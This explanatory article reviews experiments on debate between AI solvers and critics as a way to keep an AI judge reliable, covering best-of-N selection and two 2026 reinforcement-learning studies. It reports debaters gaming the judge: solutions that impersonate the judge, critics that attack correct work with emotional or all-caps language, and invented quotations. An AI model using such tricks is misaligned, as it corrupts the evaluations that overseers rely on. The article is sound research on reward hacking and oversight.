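Best-of-10 selection draws ten of the 50 solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It returns the top-scoring solution of the 50 only about 18% of the time (1 − (49/50)¹⁰).

Without a critic, more selection on the programming problems made solutions more convincing and less often correct. Adding an unselected critique largely prevented this. Using the best of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference on average. Adding a rebuttal improved solutions to the programming problems and puzzles but made the proofs worse, and selecting the rebuttals again made little difference. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer the same amount of extra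 text to think with.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training the critic helps. The experiment used so few problems that it could have missed a small benefit, and stronger proposers might learn to beat an ordinary critic. A later analysis, posted with the results, found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique usually added little. Much of debate's apparent value may therefore come from asking a noisy judge more than once.

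Selection did help on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critics more often worked out a counterexample. But in the example that Arcadia Alignment publishes, the strong critique reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation. The problem concerns a random walk on a tree. In one small case, the walker starts at a central point joined to two others and moves until it has visited both. The average number of moves is 5, but the proposed program gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and called the program right in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The strong critique gave 4 and called the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

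The search brought out a useful counterexample in the strong critique, a case where the program fails, but the critique misstated the correct answer. There is no sign that the judge checked the counterexample. A judge that answers in one word has no room to do the calculation, so its verdict probably reflects how definite the critique sounded.

### Two experiments with reinforcement learning

In 2026, two experiments used reinforcement learning to train AI models to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues ran one with Gemini models and compare it with the other, a concurrent experiment that used Qwen models. In both, an AI judge decided whether each solution was right, and the researchers did not use the correct answers to calculate the debaters' rewards. An earlier attempt by Guan and Hou, with much smaller models and different rules, had taught the debaters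 little.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the solver's ability already |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words |
| Solutions | Reached a higher peak than without a critic and stayed there | Improved throughout training |
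| Verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Became less reliable as the judge rejected more right solutions |

In the Gemini experiment, one model played both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticised them. For each problem, the training program chose a turn at random, generated several versions of it and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. It then made the model more likely to produce the versions that won more of the judge's eight votes.

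On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% when Alice trained without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and it is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

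After the peak, accuracy fell with further training when there was no critic, but held steady with debate. This matters more in practice than the peak itself, because with debate a developer without an answer key would not have to guess when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

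TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 72 of those along with 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 82% and its MCC is 0.46. If Alice becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 77%, but MCC falls to 0.24. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with debate.

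When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice didn't develop this trick, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem.

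Some of the delay in hacking could have come from slower training. To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment a quarter of the usual size, and used only half of the training examples to improve Alice's solutions. They don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable. But they also tried two other changes that might have helped the judge without a critic, and both failed. Alice hacked the judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

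Rewards also shaped the debaters' behaviour more than instructions did. One prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. By the end of training, he behaved the same way under both. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first but soon learned to ignore the instruction, because right answers won more votes. This is encouraging for Alice but less so for Bob, because his reward always depended on making her lose.

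### When the critic attacks right answers

In the Qwen experiment, Bob learned to exploit the judge by condemning solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were wrong. He always had the last word. In a version that gave him two turns, he learned to call a solution correct in the first and denounce it in the second. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge.

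Alice's solutions improved anyway, and with the Llama judge they improved more than without a critic. This is possible because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It wrongly rejects 90% of right solutions, but they still receive a higher reward on average, so training still favours them. Debate can therefore improve a model's answers while making the judge's individual verdicts much worse, which would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to use the debates themselves to check a model's work.

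The evidence from this experiment is preliminary because the main results come from one set of runs and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

### Limiting the critic's words

The Gemini experiment had the same problem before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in a separate account of the work that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that if Bob always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so Alice has nothing to learn from.

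The researchers fixed this by limiting the visible part of each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. Bob's private reasoning had no length limit. The three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Khan and colleagues had also set strict length limits, after finding that an AI judge rated debaters as more persuasive when they could write more.

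A word limit removes one way to exploit the judge, but an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Even within the limit, Bob used capital letters and told the judge that Alice had made a catastrophic, irrefutable mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described preventing judge hacking as an open challenge.

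Bob also has a built-in advantage, because he can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while her solution has to stand up to any attack. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this unfairness. Only Alice's first answer matters once training is over, so they don't mind if Bob exaggerates or even lies, as long as this makes her answers better.

Giving Alice a reply can restore some of the balance when the judge is weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then stayed reliable longest when it read a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, and became unreliable soonest when it read only a solution. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues also found that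 judges gained nothing from further speeches after the critic's opening, but their debaters were not training to win.

The arguments presented to the weakened judge were often poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded by accusing him and writing in capital letters. The rebuttal may have helped partly by giving Alice a chance to expose the invented quotations.

### Why the results differ

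The limit on the critic probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments with reinforcement learning, because the Gemini critic also overwhelmed the judge when it could write as much as it liked. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems instead. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which they think led the researchers to limit its reasoning to make room for improvement. Easy problems may also have trained the critic to discredit correct work, because when nearly every solution is right, it has few real errors to find and can't win often any other way. The experiments also differed in their models and in the number of turns, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

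Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an ordinary critic is enough, but Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that Alice did no better with a fixed critic than with none. The amount of search may explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten solutions gives a proposer little chance to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses, but in reinforcement learning Alice can find a weakness and keep using it on every problem.

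Another result from the Gemini experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice hacked the judge sooner. Her ability to win the judge's approval also carried over to new problems better than her mathematical ability did. This makes sense if the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A test with best-of-N selection would miss this kind of hacking, so good results on such a test don't guarantee good results in training.

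### Convincing the judge of the truth

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether rewarding Bob for honesty would make him a better critic. They kept Alice's model fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. In one, he earned a reward for correctly saying whether Alice's solution was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he earned a reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict, and he improved slowly. But when Bob's only aim was to make Alice lose and he had no word limit, he soon won almost every time.

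Bob could therefore recognise many errors that he could not get the judge to accept. Saunders and colleagues had seen a similar gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its initial judgement too rarely. The task was also harder in one respect, because Bob had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

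The scoring rule may have added to the difficulty. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even if Bob shows that her fourth step is wrong, her answer could be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out. Debate is supposed to spare a weak judge this work by reducing a dispute to one step the judge can check. Rewarding sound reasoning as well as right answers might give honest criticism more influence, but the developer would need a reliable way to score the reasoning.

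### Tasks without an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. The researchers mostly kept the answers out of training but used them to check whether a design worked. This is how they could tell, for example, that accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

A developer training a model to plan research or weigh competing values would not have that information. Some failures would still be obvious from how often the critic wins, but the developer would find it much harder to notice a judge becoming less reliable while Alice and Bob continued to win at normal rates. Kenton and colleagues also expect a judge to have more trouble telling plausible arguments from sound ones on such tasks than in mathematics.

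For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training small debaters with a small judge and using a much stronger model's verdicts as the key. Researchers could then check whether debate keeps the small judge reliable outside mathematics. They could not run this check on the most capable models, because no stronger model could supply the verdicts.
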